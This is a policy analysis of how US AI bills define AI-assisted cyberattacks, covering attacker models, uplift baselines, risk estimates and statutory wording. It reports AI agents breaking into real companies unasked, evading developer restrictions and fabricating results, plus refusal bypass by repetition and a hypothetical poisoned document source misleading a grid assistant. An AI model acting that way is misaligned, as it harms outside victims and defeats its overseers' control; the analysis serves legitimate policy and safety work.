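A transmission operator moves high-voltage power across a region. It has specialist staff and must follow cybersecurity standards overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It also plans its network to survive the sudden loss of any single major line or power plant, so customers may not notice if an attacker trips one breaker. But the grid stores little electricity compared with what it carries, and a failure that exceeds those plans spreads within minutes. In August 2003, an accidental software fault silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility while its lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An attacker who kept operators from seeing such failures might therefore do more harm than one who opened a breaker.

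Remedies differ accordingly. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defenses at large water utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both.

Hospitals and banks are different because much of their service depends on data systems. Attackers who encrypt patient records or payment systems disrupt that service without touching any industrial equipment. Once attackers have broken in, they may therefore need to do very little more to cause a disruption.

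### When operators share a supplier

Most of the cases so far involve one operator at a time, and operators are partly protected because an attacker has to learn each one's layout. That protection is weaker when many operators depend on the same supplier. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and encrypted its systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country couldn't process payments for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care. The parent company, UnitedHealth, put its own cost for the year at about $3 billion.

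When a shared service fails, physical supply may be less affected. In February 2022, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled satellite modems across Europe, and the German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating power on their own. If they had needed commands sent over that link to run, they would probably have stopped. To judge a shared dependency, a drafter therefore needs to ask what operators can still do without it.

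The July water attacks involved a weaker form of sharing, in which separate towns had installed the same controllers. The Siemens warning also raised concerns about contractors with remote access to many plants, since an owner may not know that its equipment is exposed. An attacker who compromised one such contractor might reach all its clients. The attacker would still have to understand each site to do lasting damage, but could use the same method to lock operators out of many sites.

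Thapa and colleagues describe a newer dependency, in which operators rely on the same AI models and data. In their hypothetical example, a transmission operator uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document source that the assistant consults, and an engineer under time pressure accepts a plausible but unsafe recommendation. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, spreading the problem and delaying recovery. The attacker never has to break into the control network, because a trusted employee carries out the action. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, so it can justify asking developers about such uses, but it doesn't show that grids already face this failure.

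### What a drafter may assume about disruption

A drafter can safely assume that attackers are able to interrupt small utilities for hours, and that a model can help an intruder in an office network find the route to the plant. Drafters can write a clause based on the second assumption without predicting blackouts. The Monterrey attacker disrupted nothing, so a bill that covered only completed outages would exclude the case, even though a developer could have tested beforehand whether its model would give that help.

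No public evidence supports the assumption that a current model lets an ordinary criminal black out a region. It is also unsafe to assume that AI will remain unable to cause physical effects. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April and completed it in May. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that downloadable models trailed the leaders by 4 to 7 months. Counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April, that lag would have put the arrival of comparable downloadable models between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that the estimate doesn't predict whether they will match so large a jump.

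The law's wording should distinguish three events: entry to an operator's office network, access to its control systems, and loss of the service. "An attack on the power grid" could mean any of them. On the public evidence, Volt Typhoon's years in office networks would count only as entry, but officials considered them preparation for causing a loss of service. A drafter who wants the law to apply before service is lost has to name access to control systems as a separate event. In health care and finance, where there may be no separate control system, the drafter has to name loss of the data service instead.

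## Choosing the attacker the bill is written against

A teenager who finds an exposed pump controller and a state agency that has spent years inside a grid operator's network need different kinds of help from a model. Before defining any conduct, a drafter has to decide which attacker to assume, how that attacker gets access to the model, how well the target defends itself, and what baseline to measure the model's help against. If the bill leaves these choices open, each developer will make them in its own safety framework.

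AI developers already differ in the attackers they consider. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in company frameworks as of January 2026. Amazon's concerned a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's covered both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. Magic, a company that builds coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. OpenAI described what the model could do without naming an attacker. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

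### Who attacks

In 2024 the US research institute RAND published a five-level scale of hacking operations, in a report on protecting model weights from theft. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the scale to build nine attack scenarios and estimates how much AI adds to the losses from each. The lowest level, OC1, is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

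The scale ranks operations rather than people, and a state service can also run a cheap operation. A developer can therefore learn little about what to test from a clause about "state actors", and much more from one that specifies "ten professionals with $1 million".

A model mostly supplies an amateur with skill. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical ability who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. A professional group already has the skill, so the model mainly saves it time. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between an attacker's level and the estimated increase in losses, so weaker attackers don't necessarily gain more.

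A model that attacks without being asked can't be placed on this scale, because it isn't helping a human attacker. The expected damage depends on how many runs give the model a way to reach real systems, how often the model uses it, and what it finds there. A bill that covers this case needs a separate test for it.

### How the attacker gets the model

| Route | Controls the developer keeps | Duty most likely to help |
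|---|---|---|
| Public service | Refusals, classifiers, account bans, logs | Monitoring use and responding to suspicious accounts |
| Restricted access | The same, plus a choice of customers | Vetting customers and checking how they protect their accounts |
| Stolen weights | None over the stolen copy | Protecting the weights before anyone steals them |
| Open-weight copy | Refusal training, which users can often remove | Testing before release |

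Murray and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every attacker can use the model's full abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight copy. They point out that attackers still defeat the safeguards on leading models, and suggest that future work could multiply the estimate by the probability of getting access.

Assuming that safeguards are off makes sense for an attacker who has stolen the model's weights, but it gives a developer no credit for safeguards that work. A bill that requires risk assessments should therefore require two estimates of the risk, one with the safeguards on and one with them off.

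### How well the target defends itself

Four of the nine scenarios form two pairs, each setting the same kind of attacker against a smaller and a larger target. For ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, AI increased the estimated number of successful attacks on small companies much more than on large ones. For infrastructure, the estimates showed more attackers turning to large operators as AI improved, but successful attacks on them still rose less than those on smaller operators.

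The typical "smaller" operator in these scenarios, however, is an electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers, much larger than the town water plants that intruders disrupted in July 2026. Murray and colleagues also left out amateurs attacking infrastructure because they considered such attacks generally unrealistic. That may have been a sensible way to limit the work, but a legislator worried about amateurs can't draw reassurance from the results.

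Including the amateur would have raised another difficulty. If no amateur succeeds today, the starting rate is zero, so the change can't be expressed as a multiple or a percentage increase. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any attack that doesn't yet happen. In such cases, the drafter has to ask for an estimate of the number of new attacks.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is an attacker's chance of success with the new model minus the same attacker's chance with the comparison tools, given the same target and the same time. It can also be a ratio, the first chance divided by the second. The table uses invented figures for one attacker, who succeeds 20 percent of the time with the new model.

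| Comparison point | Success with the comparison tools | Uplift in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 18 | 10 |
| Last year's best AI | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Best freely available model | 18% | 2 | 1.1 |

Suppose a bill applied to any model that at least tripled an attacker's chance of success. This model far exceeds that threshold when compared with no AI, but appears harmless when compared with either of the other baselines, even though the attacker breaks into just as many companies.

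Jackson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others that shows the same effect when AI is compared with people. An automated AI system researched its targets and sent them personalized phishing emails. The click-through rate was 54 percent, about the same as for emails by human experts, while ordinary phishing emails got 12 percent. The AI's emails were therefore 4.5 times as effective as the ordinary ones a criminal might otherwise send. A criminal who would otherwise hire experts would get about the same click-through rate from the AI but might pay much less.

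Each comparison point has a weakness. The baseline of attackers without AI becomes harder to measure every year, as fewer attackers work that way. Murray and colleagues had to build their baseline largely from records that predate criminals' widespread use of AI. Comparing each model with last year's misses a large increase that happens in small steps. If the chance of a successful attack grew by half each year, no model would double the previous year's chance, but after five years it would be more than seven times as high.

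A model's uplift over the best free model can disappear without any change to the model itself. In the invented example, this would happen if someone released an open-weight model that also succeeds 20 percent of the time. Jackson and colleagues object that company frameworks that compare new models with existing AI can gradually normalize intolerable risks.

The free-model comparison is still the right way to judge whether withholding a particular model would prevent attacks, since withholding it would prevent few if attackers can download an equally good one. But it is a poor way to decide whether a developer must assess a model at all, because several developers could each excuse themselves by pointing to the others. It makes sense to use the no-AI comparison for testing and reporting, and the free-model comparison for decisions to delay or restrict a release. The federal bill's exclusion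 for information that is already public raises the same question, so its drafters should specify the date by which the information must have been available.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly loss in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Because these factors are multiplied, the loss would roughly double if AI raised each of them by only 20 percent.

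Their ransomware scenario, for example, has ten professional groups, each making 200 attempts a year against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery rather than ransom. Multiplying these figures gives losses of about $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs rest on data, such as the recovery cost, which comes from an industry survey. But the figure of ten groups comes from assuming 700 groups and multiplying by a series of rough fractions, such as the share that targets companies of this size. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three estimates. One of them, 400, is the number of attempts a group would need to collect about one ransom a month and keep its members motivated.

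The 6.4 percent is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving between machines. If every step succeeded 74 percent of the time, the attack would succeed about 7 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if every step succeeded 80 percent of the time. An expert who is slightly more optimistic about each step can therefore double the final estimate.

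To account for AI, Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. They start with the hardest task a model can solve on a standard hacking test. That result changes the estimated probability of each step in the attack, and they then use repeated random sampling to produce a range of yearly losses.

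No data set shows how a test score changes a criminal's chance of success. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the relationship is too complex to measure directly, so experts give their best guesses and plausible ranges instead, as they do in the nuclear industry. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

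For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. They could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario, where the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, the highest about 200 times the lowest. The most common value is about $103 million. That figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the $102 million is a product of best guesses, so their closeness doesn't show that AI adds nothing. On average, the estimates rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage, partly because the simulated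 experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates had.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures are also out of date, because one of the two AI systems they used to represent the best available was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have far surpassed.

Jackson and colleagues propose the same kind of network for setting thresholds. Their phishing example would link variables such as message quality, the number of attacks and the strength of countermeasures. The network can be useful without a history of catastrophes, but it needs constant upkeep. They warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand, which would bias the inputs. Even a precise estimate would not settle how much risk is tolerable, which they call a societal question rather than a statistical one.

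These models are therefore most useful to a drafter as a checklist. If a developer claims that its AI system adds little risk, the regulator can ask which of the four numbers it estimated, who supplied the estimate, and whether its conclusion would still hold under a different guess.

### Many small attacks or a few large ones

In an example with invented figures, 2,000 criminals each make five attempts a year and five state groups each make four.

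| Invented figures | Criminals | State groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $50 million |
| Success rate without the model | 0.2% | 30% |
| Success rate with the model | 2% | 40% |
| Yearly loss without the model | $40 million | $300 million |
| Yearly loss with the model | $400 million | $400 million |
| Added loss | $360 million | $100 million |

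The state groups' success rate rises by 10 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the criminals. The criminals still cause the larger added loss, because the model multiplies their success rate by ten and they make 500 times as many attempts as the state groups. None of the attacks comes near $1 billion in damage. The typical state attack would have to do 20 times as much damage to reach that amount, and a bill that counts only single incidents of that size would ignore all 208 successful attacks.

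The ranking depends on the number of criminals and their access. With fewer than about 560 criminals, the state groups would account for more of the added loss. If safeguards on a public service stopped nine in ten criminals from getting any help, the added loss from criminals would fall from $360 million to $36 million.

Average losses also don't show how likely rare disasters are. Suppose one in 100 successful state attacks costs $3 billion and the rest cost about $20 million each. The average is still about $50 million, but a billion-dollar attack happens about once in 17 years without the model and once in 12 or 13 years with it. Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles such extremes poorly. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss, which is the figure needed for a billion-dollar threshold.

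*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attacks can also spread to connected systems. A criminal who breaks into a shared supplier, as happened at Change Healthcare, could cause far more than $2 million in damage.

A drafter who wants to reduce total losses should write the bill mainly against professional criminal groups and count their attacks together. A drafter who wants to prevent a single catastrophe should write it against state groups and attacks on shared suppliers, and accept that it will do little about everyday crime. Either aim is defensible, but a sponsor shouldn't use the total cost of cybercrime to justify a bill that covers only the single catastrophe.

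### How long a domestic law can hold a capability back

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched the leading models of February on AISI's individual tasks, which puts it at the short end of that range. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than individual tasks.

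Other estimates are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes a senior AISI official who put the gap at five to seven months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for AI in general.

A later test suggests that the gap may not have kept narrowing. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. This margin doesn't show how many months behind Kimi K3 is, because one large advance by the leaders can suddenly open a wide gap. But the result fits AISI's warning that open models might not repeat the spring 2026 jump as soon as past lags would suggest.

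Weaker models still matter because they are cheap and hard to control. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attempts to develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. At list prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An amateur with $1,000 could afford 11 attempts with Claude or about 840 with DeepSeek, though more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

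A law that binds only American developers can't make Chinese ones test their models or keep the weights private. On AISI's estimate, any capability that American developers withheld under the law would be available elsewhere within months. Opponents can fairly say that such a law imposes costs on domestic companies without removing the danger.

That argument is strong against rules whose only benefit is to stop users from getting help, since the benefit shrinks once a comparable free model appears. It is weaker against rules that require developers to test their models and secure the weights. Tests of the leading models show what attackers will probably be able to download later, and anyone who steals the weights gets the capability immediately instead of waiting for a comparable free model. Delaying attackers' access is also useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

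### Can defenders use the time?

Defenders can use the same models, and a software maker that finds a flaw can fix it once for every customer. Murray and colleagues left these defensive gains out of their estimates, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their figures therefore assume that defenses stay the same, and probably overstate the loss for any organization that improves them.

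But a repair protects only those who install it. A 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, cited by Murray and colleagues, found that criminals often had a working attack less than a week after an important update came out. Four months later, as many as 10 percent of devices might still lack the update.

Those figures predate the current models, which could speed up both attackers and defenders. But four months is the short end of AISI's estimated lag. If patching is no faster now, up to a tenth of devices could still be vulnerable when a comparable free model arrives. Industrial equipment may take longer to patch, since a plant often has to stop a process to update the machine that runs it.

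Finding more flaws can make things worse for a while. Suppose a small utility can install ten updates a month and its suppliers issue eight, so it keeps up. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they issue 20, the utility falls behind by ten a month and has 60 uninstalled updates after half a year. Each of those updates is public and can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. A large software company that updates its own servers automatically would have no such backlog.

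The balance between attack and defense therefore differs between targets, so a single national assumption would be wrong for many of them. For small utilities and hospitals, it is prudent to assume that the attacker already knows about a flaw the target has not yet patched. A developer can test for this case before release by giving its model a published update and measuring how quickly it produces a working attack on the old version.

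## Defining the conduct: attacks by people using AI and attacks by AI alone

A developer has a legal reason to measure how fast its model turns a published update into a working attack only if the law treats that kind of help as dangerous. California's SB 53 probably doesn't, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The federal FRONTIER Act also covers some help to human attackers, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered more.

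### The operative words

AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces SB 1047 in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In that copy, the bill had two main clauses on hacking. One covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether or not a person was in charge. The other covered serious crimes against any target if the model acted with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision. A catch-all clause covered other harms of comparable severity.

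SB 53 put cyberattacks and autonomous crimes into a single clause and applied the stricter condition, "no meaningful" human oversight, to both. The enacted text's separate clause on "expert-level assistance" does not cover hacking (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York uses the same wording in S8828, the bill that replaces the RAISE Act's original text (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

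The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, keeps the autonomous clause but drops the word "supervision". That probably changes little, because supervising an attack is a way of overseeing it. The larger change is to the assistance clause, which covers help "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a cyber weapon.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico reported on October 16. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only over the risk of a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, or a cyberattack. Press accounts don't quote the clause. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft mirrors language in SB 53, and the law firm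 Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces its language to California's laws. If the draft also copies SB 53's autonomy condition, it has the same limits as SB 53; otherwise, it also covers attacks by people using AI.

| Text | Cyber conduct covered | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attacking critical infrastructure or giving precise instructions for it; serious crimes with "limited" human oversight | A person who needs the model's instructions or labor; a model acting largely alone |
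| SB 53 and S8828 | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | A model that nobody is steering |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or intervention; non-public help with a "cyber weapon" | A model that nobody is steering; a weapon-maker who can't get the same help elsewhere |
| Anthropic's draft (press accounts) | A cyberattack | Unclear |

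SB 53, S8828 and the FRONTIER Act also cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The text requires the model to do the evading, but when a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the criminal does it. A lawyer might still argue that the laws cover this case, since the model does something its developer tried to prevent.

### Does SB 53 cover an attack that a person directs?

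The campaign by GTG-1002, the Chinese state group, is hard to classify because the model carried out most of the operation while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

One argument for leaving such attacks out is that "no meaningful" applies to all three nouns that follow it, so meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision is enough on its own to take an attack outside the clause. Deciding whether an attack goes ahead is intervention in any ordinary sense. The legislature also wrote a clause on assistance for the other weapons, so it could have written one for cyberattacks. Instead, it deleted the broader wording of July 2025, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". California courts generally treat such a deletion as strong evidence that the final law doesn't include what the legislature took out.

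Outside summaries give the same reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes this part of the law as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to a cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention". Neither organization was arguing about directed attacks, so their agreement shows only how a careful reader understands the wording.

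The opposing argument depends on the word "meaningful". The legislature could have written "no human oversight", so the clause must allow for some human involvement. GTG-1002's operators spent minutes on decisions that set off hours of work by the model, which sometimes fabricated results. A person who approves a step without understanding it may not be overseeing it meaningfully. "Human oversight" in AI policy also usually means a safeguard, a person who can stop a system from doing harm, and someone who wants the harm is not overseeing the model in that sense.

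A lawyer could also argue that "conduct" means only part of the attack, such as the hours between two approvals when the model broke into one system. Perhaps nobody intervened during those hours, although people plainly intervened in the campaign as a whole.

SB 53's stated purpose gives the broad reading some support. Its findings name risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". The parallel finding in New York's S8828 mentions neither malicious uses nor hacking, so there is less support there for reading the same operative words broadly. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a guide for the public, describes SB 53 as requiring tests of whether models can "enable" cybercrime. The guide gives the final bill's revenue threshold, so it isn't simply describing the July text, but a newsroom's summary carries little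 legal weight.

The narrow reading fits GTG-1002 better. The operators' decisions were brief, but they determined whom the group attacked and whether the attacks went ahead. The safeguard argument is clever but doesn't fit the text, under which the only test is whether the oversight was human and meaningful, regardless of the overseer's motives. A court can use a finding to choose between two plausible meanings, but not to restore words that the legislature deleted.

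SB 53 arguably covers some attacks that people order but don't manage, such as when a criminal names a target, starts the model and walks away. Oversight, intervention and supervision all describe what someone does while the work is under way, and the criminal's order came beforehand. An automated program that approves the model's requests wouldn't count as oversight either, because it isn't human.

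An attacker who checks the model's work closely is more likely to succeed, but the attack is then less likely to fall within the law. The developer may also be unable to tell the two kinds of attack apart, because its logs record what the user typed but not whether anyone was watching.

The gap is smaller for testing than for safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to assess risks, and a model that can do most of an attack under a person's direction may soon be able to do all of it alone. A developer that tests for unsupervised attacks will therefore learn much of what it needs to know about attacks that people direct. Those tests would miss help that is useful only to a person, such as explaining what a treatment plant's controls do, and the developer could legally leave that help out of its safety framework.

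### The missing explanation

California's reason for narrowing the clause isn't in the public record. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes includes "narrowing and refining various definitions" and merging the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention the cyberattack clause.

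Opponents' letters don't explain the change. In their letter in that analysis, the business groups object to the revenue threshold, the treatment of companies that modify models, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and penalties, but don't discuss which cyberattacks the bill should cover. That is only weak evidence that nobody had complained, because the groups wrote after the September amendments and would have had no reason to repeat an objection the sponsors had already met. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 concerned the size of models and where people deploy them, so it doesn't explain the change either.

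The narrowing may have come from the merger. In July, the bill listed cyberattacks and autonomous crimes separately, and only the crimes had a condition about human involvement. When the drafters combined the two, the condition applied to both. They may have intended this or only meant to shorten the text.

Another possible explanation is that the drafters wanted the law to focus on what is new about AI. Committee staff wrote that because frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting", they might commit crimes in ways earlier technologies could not. This fits the working group's advice to look at marginal risk. But it doesn't fully explain the clause, because in the same passage the staff also worry about a model writing malware, which would be helping a person.

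A developer might also have feared that "assist in a cyberattack" would cover ordinary programming help. That concern would be a good reason to narrow the clause, but neither committee analysis shows that anyone raised it. A sponsor who borrows SB 53's wording shouldn't claim that California studied human-directed attacks and decided to exclude them.

### "Cyberattack" and "cyber weapon"

SB 1047, SB 53, S8828 and the FRONTIER Act use the word "cyberattack" without defining it. SB 1047 did define critical infrastructure, in terms close to the federal definition.

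In everyday use, "cyberattack" includes stealing data. Military lawyers often reserve "attack" for operations that injure people or damage things, and treat spying separately. A developer could use that narrower definition to argue that GTG-1002 carried out espionage, not an attack.

The word "attack" also suggests a purpose. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models broke into real companies that they mistook for part of an exercise, and a court might doubt that a model "attacks" a system it believes is a training target. The rest of the clause doesn't settle this. For theft and extortion, the test in the texts is whether the conduct would be a crime if a person had done it, but that test doesn't apply to cyberattacks.

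"Cyber weapon" appears only in the FRONTIER Act, and neither the bill's definitions nor the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains the term. Ransomware built to shut down hospitals would probably count. It is much less clear whether the term includes a phishing email, a stolen password, or a short program that proves a flaw exists, which a defender might write to test a repair.

Courts often interpret an item in a list in light of the other items, which here are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That favors limiting the term to software capable of mass harm. The argument against this limit is that the bill already requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the term doesn't need to exclude small attacks.

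Another difficulty is that the clause covers help in the "development or release" of a cyber weapon, and many intruders develop nothing. The criminals who broke into Change Healthcare used a stolen password, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on common open-source tools. A model that expertly operated those tools might greatly help an attacker without helping to develop or release anything.

### Foreseeable and material risk

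In SB 53, S8828 and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated it. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that it could not foresee someone using its model to hack, or its model breaking into an outside company during a test.

Materiality is harder to judge because the texts don't say how likely a harm has to be. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-500 chance each year that its model will contribute to a $2 billion attack. The average loss is $4 million a year, which is small for a company with billions in revenue and large for the victims. Two developers could agree on that estimate and still disagree in good faith about whether the risk is material. The FRONTIER Act could eventually resolve such disagreements, since the new federal official would have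 to set minimum requirements for how developers identify risk thresholds. SB 53 leaves the question to each developer's framework.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that this language requires employees who report a danger under SB 53 to show more than a good-faith concern, and that companies read such qualifications in ways that narrow the law. The criticism is fair, because an employee may know that a safeguard has failed without being able to show how a stranger might exploit the failure.

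### Material contribution

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. The activities listed are development, storage, use and deployment. Storage matters when weights are stolen, because a developer that guarded its model carelessly may have contributed to the thief's attack.

SB 1047 instead covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". An unsigned explainer, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

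A but-for test gives very different answers depending on the comparison. Take the invented attacker from the discussion of uplift, who succeeds 20 percent of the time with a new model. Suppose one attack has succeeded, and assume the new model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. The chance that the model made the difference is the uplift divided by the success rate with the model:

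- Compared with no AI: (20 − 2) / 20 = 90 percent.
- Compared with last year's AI: (20 − 10) / 20 = 50 percent.
- Compared with the best free model: (20 − 18) / 20 = 10 percent.

Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, which here means that the model must more than double the attacker's chance of success. This model easily more than doubles it compared with using no AI, falls just short of doubling it compared with last year's AI, and falls far short compared with the free model. American courts have used similar arithmetic to decide whether a chemical caused a plaintiff's illness.

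"Materially contribute" is probably easier to satisfy. In its ordinary meaning, a model contributes materially if it did a substantial part of what produced the harm, even if something else could have done the same. A model that wrote the code that shut down a hospital would meet this test. But none of the texts defines the phrase, and a developer has good reason to argue for the but-for test with the free model as the baseline. A drafter who wants the easier test should add that a contribution can be material even if the attacker could have obtained similar help from another AI model.

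S8828 also preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer could blame the attacker, or a utility that never changed its default passwords. The provision doesn't guarantee that this argument will succeed, and two parties can both contribute to the same loss.

### The exclusion for public information

SB 53, S8828 and the FRONTIER Act all exclude risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The last condition is valuable because it prevents a developer from excusing its model's output by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

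SB 1047's version was stricter in requiring that the information be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". A post on an obscure criminal forum might not have met that test, but it might count under SB 53. SB 1047 was looser in that it disregarded only other models covered by the bill, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller model below the threshold.

The exclusion applies to information, so it doesn't protect a model that carries out an attack, even if the model follows published instructions. It also shouldn't protect a model that combines public facts into something new. A pump controller's manual, a map of the utility's sites and a description of a known flaw may all be online, but a plan that uses them to stop the pumps in one town isn't available anywhere in a similar form. Similarly, a software update may be public, but the working attack that a model derives from it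 is not.

The FRONTIER Act's cyber weapon clause partly undoes this careful wording. It covers only assistance that is "not publicly available" and, unlike the exclusion, doesn't say that other AI models don't count as public sources. If a free model already gives the same help, a developer can argue that the help is publicly available and the clause doesn't apply. As downloadable models improve, that argument could shrink what the clause covers. The drafters could prevent this by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to this clause too.

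### Harm in combination with other software

The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. In practice, it reassures developers that harm doesn't meet the definition merely because the attacker's tools included a model.

The hacking program ARTEX runs on whatever model its user connects. If that model plans the intrusion and chooses the commands, it contributes materially to the attack, even though ARTEX executes the commands. A model probably doesn't contribute materially if it only translates the ransom note into Korean.

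Attackers can also divide the work, asking one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write the code and a third to manage the stolen files. Each developer could then say that its part was minor or looked harmless. SB 1047 mentioned combinations with "other models" and included a test of whether the covered model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause harm. The later texts dropped those words. A court could still find that several models each contributed materially to one attack, but a drafter can remove the doubt by stating this possibility in the law.

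### Four cases

The table covers only conduct and causation, and the damage in every case is assumed to be large enough. In the hospital case, a criminal group asks a model to write code and then uses the code to disable a hospital network. In the manual case, a model repeats a published equipment manual to someone who later attacks that equipment.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 and S8828 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft |
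|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain | Depends on whether it has an autonomy condition |
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, as reported |
| Hospital network | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Depends on whether it has an autonomy condition |
| Public manual | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered, if it copies California's exclusion |

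SB 1047 would probably have covered GTG-1002. Some of the targets, such as banks and chemical manufacturers, could count as critical infrastructure, and human involvement in the attacks on the others was arguably "limited", since the model did most of the work. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act depends on whether running common hacking tools, or writing code for a particular target, counts as help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon.

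The Hugging Face break-in is the easiest case for the later texts to cover. Nobody asked the agents to attack the company, and they got around OpenAI's restrictions, so both the autonomy clause and the clause on evading control apply. Even if OpenAI's staff were monitoring the tests, they didn't know about the attack while it was happening, which is hard to call meaningful oversight. SB 1047's infrastructure clause might not have applied to an attack on a company that hosts AI models, though its clause on autonomous crime probably would have.

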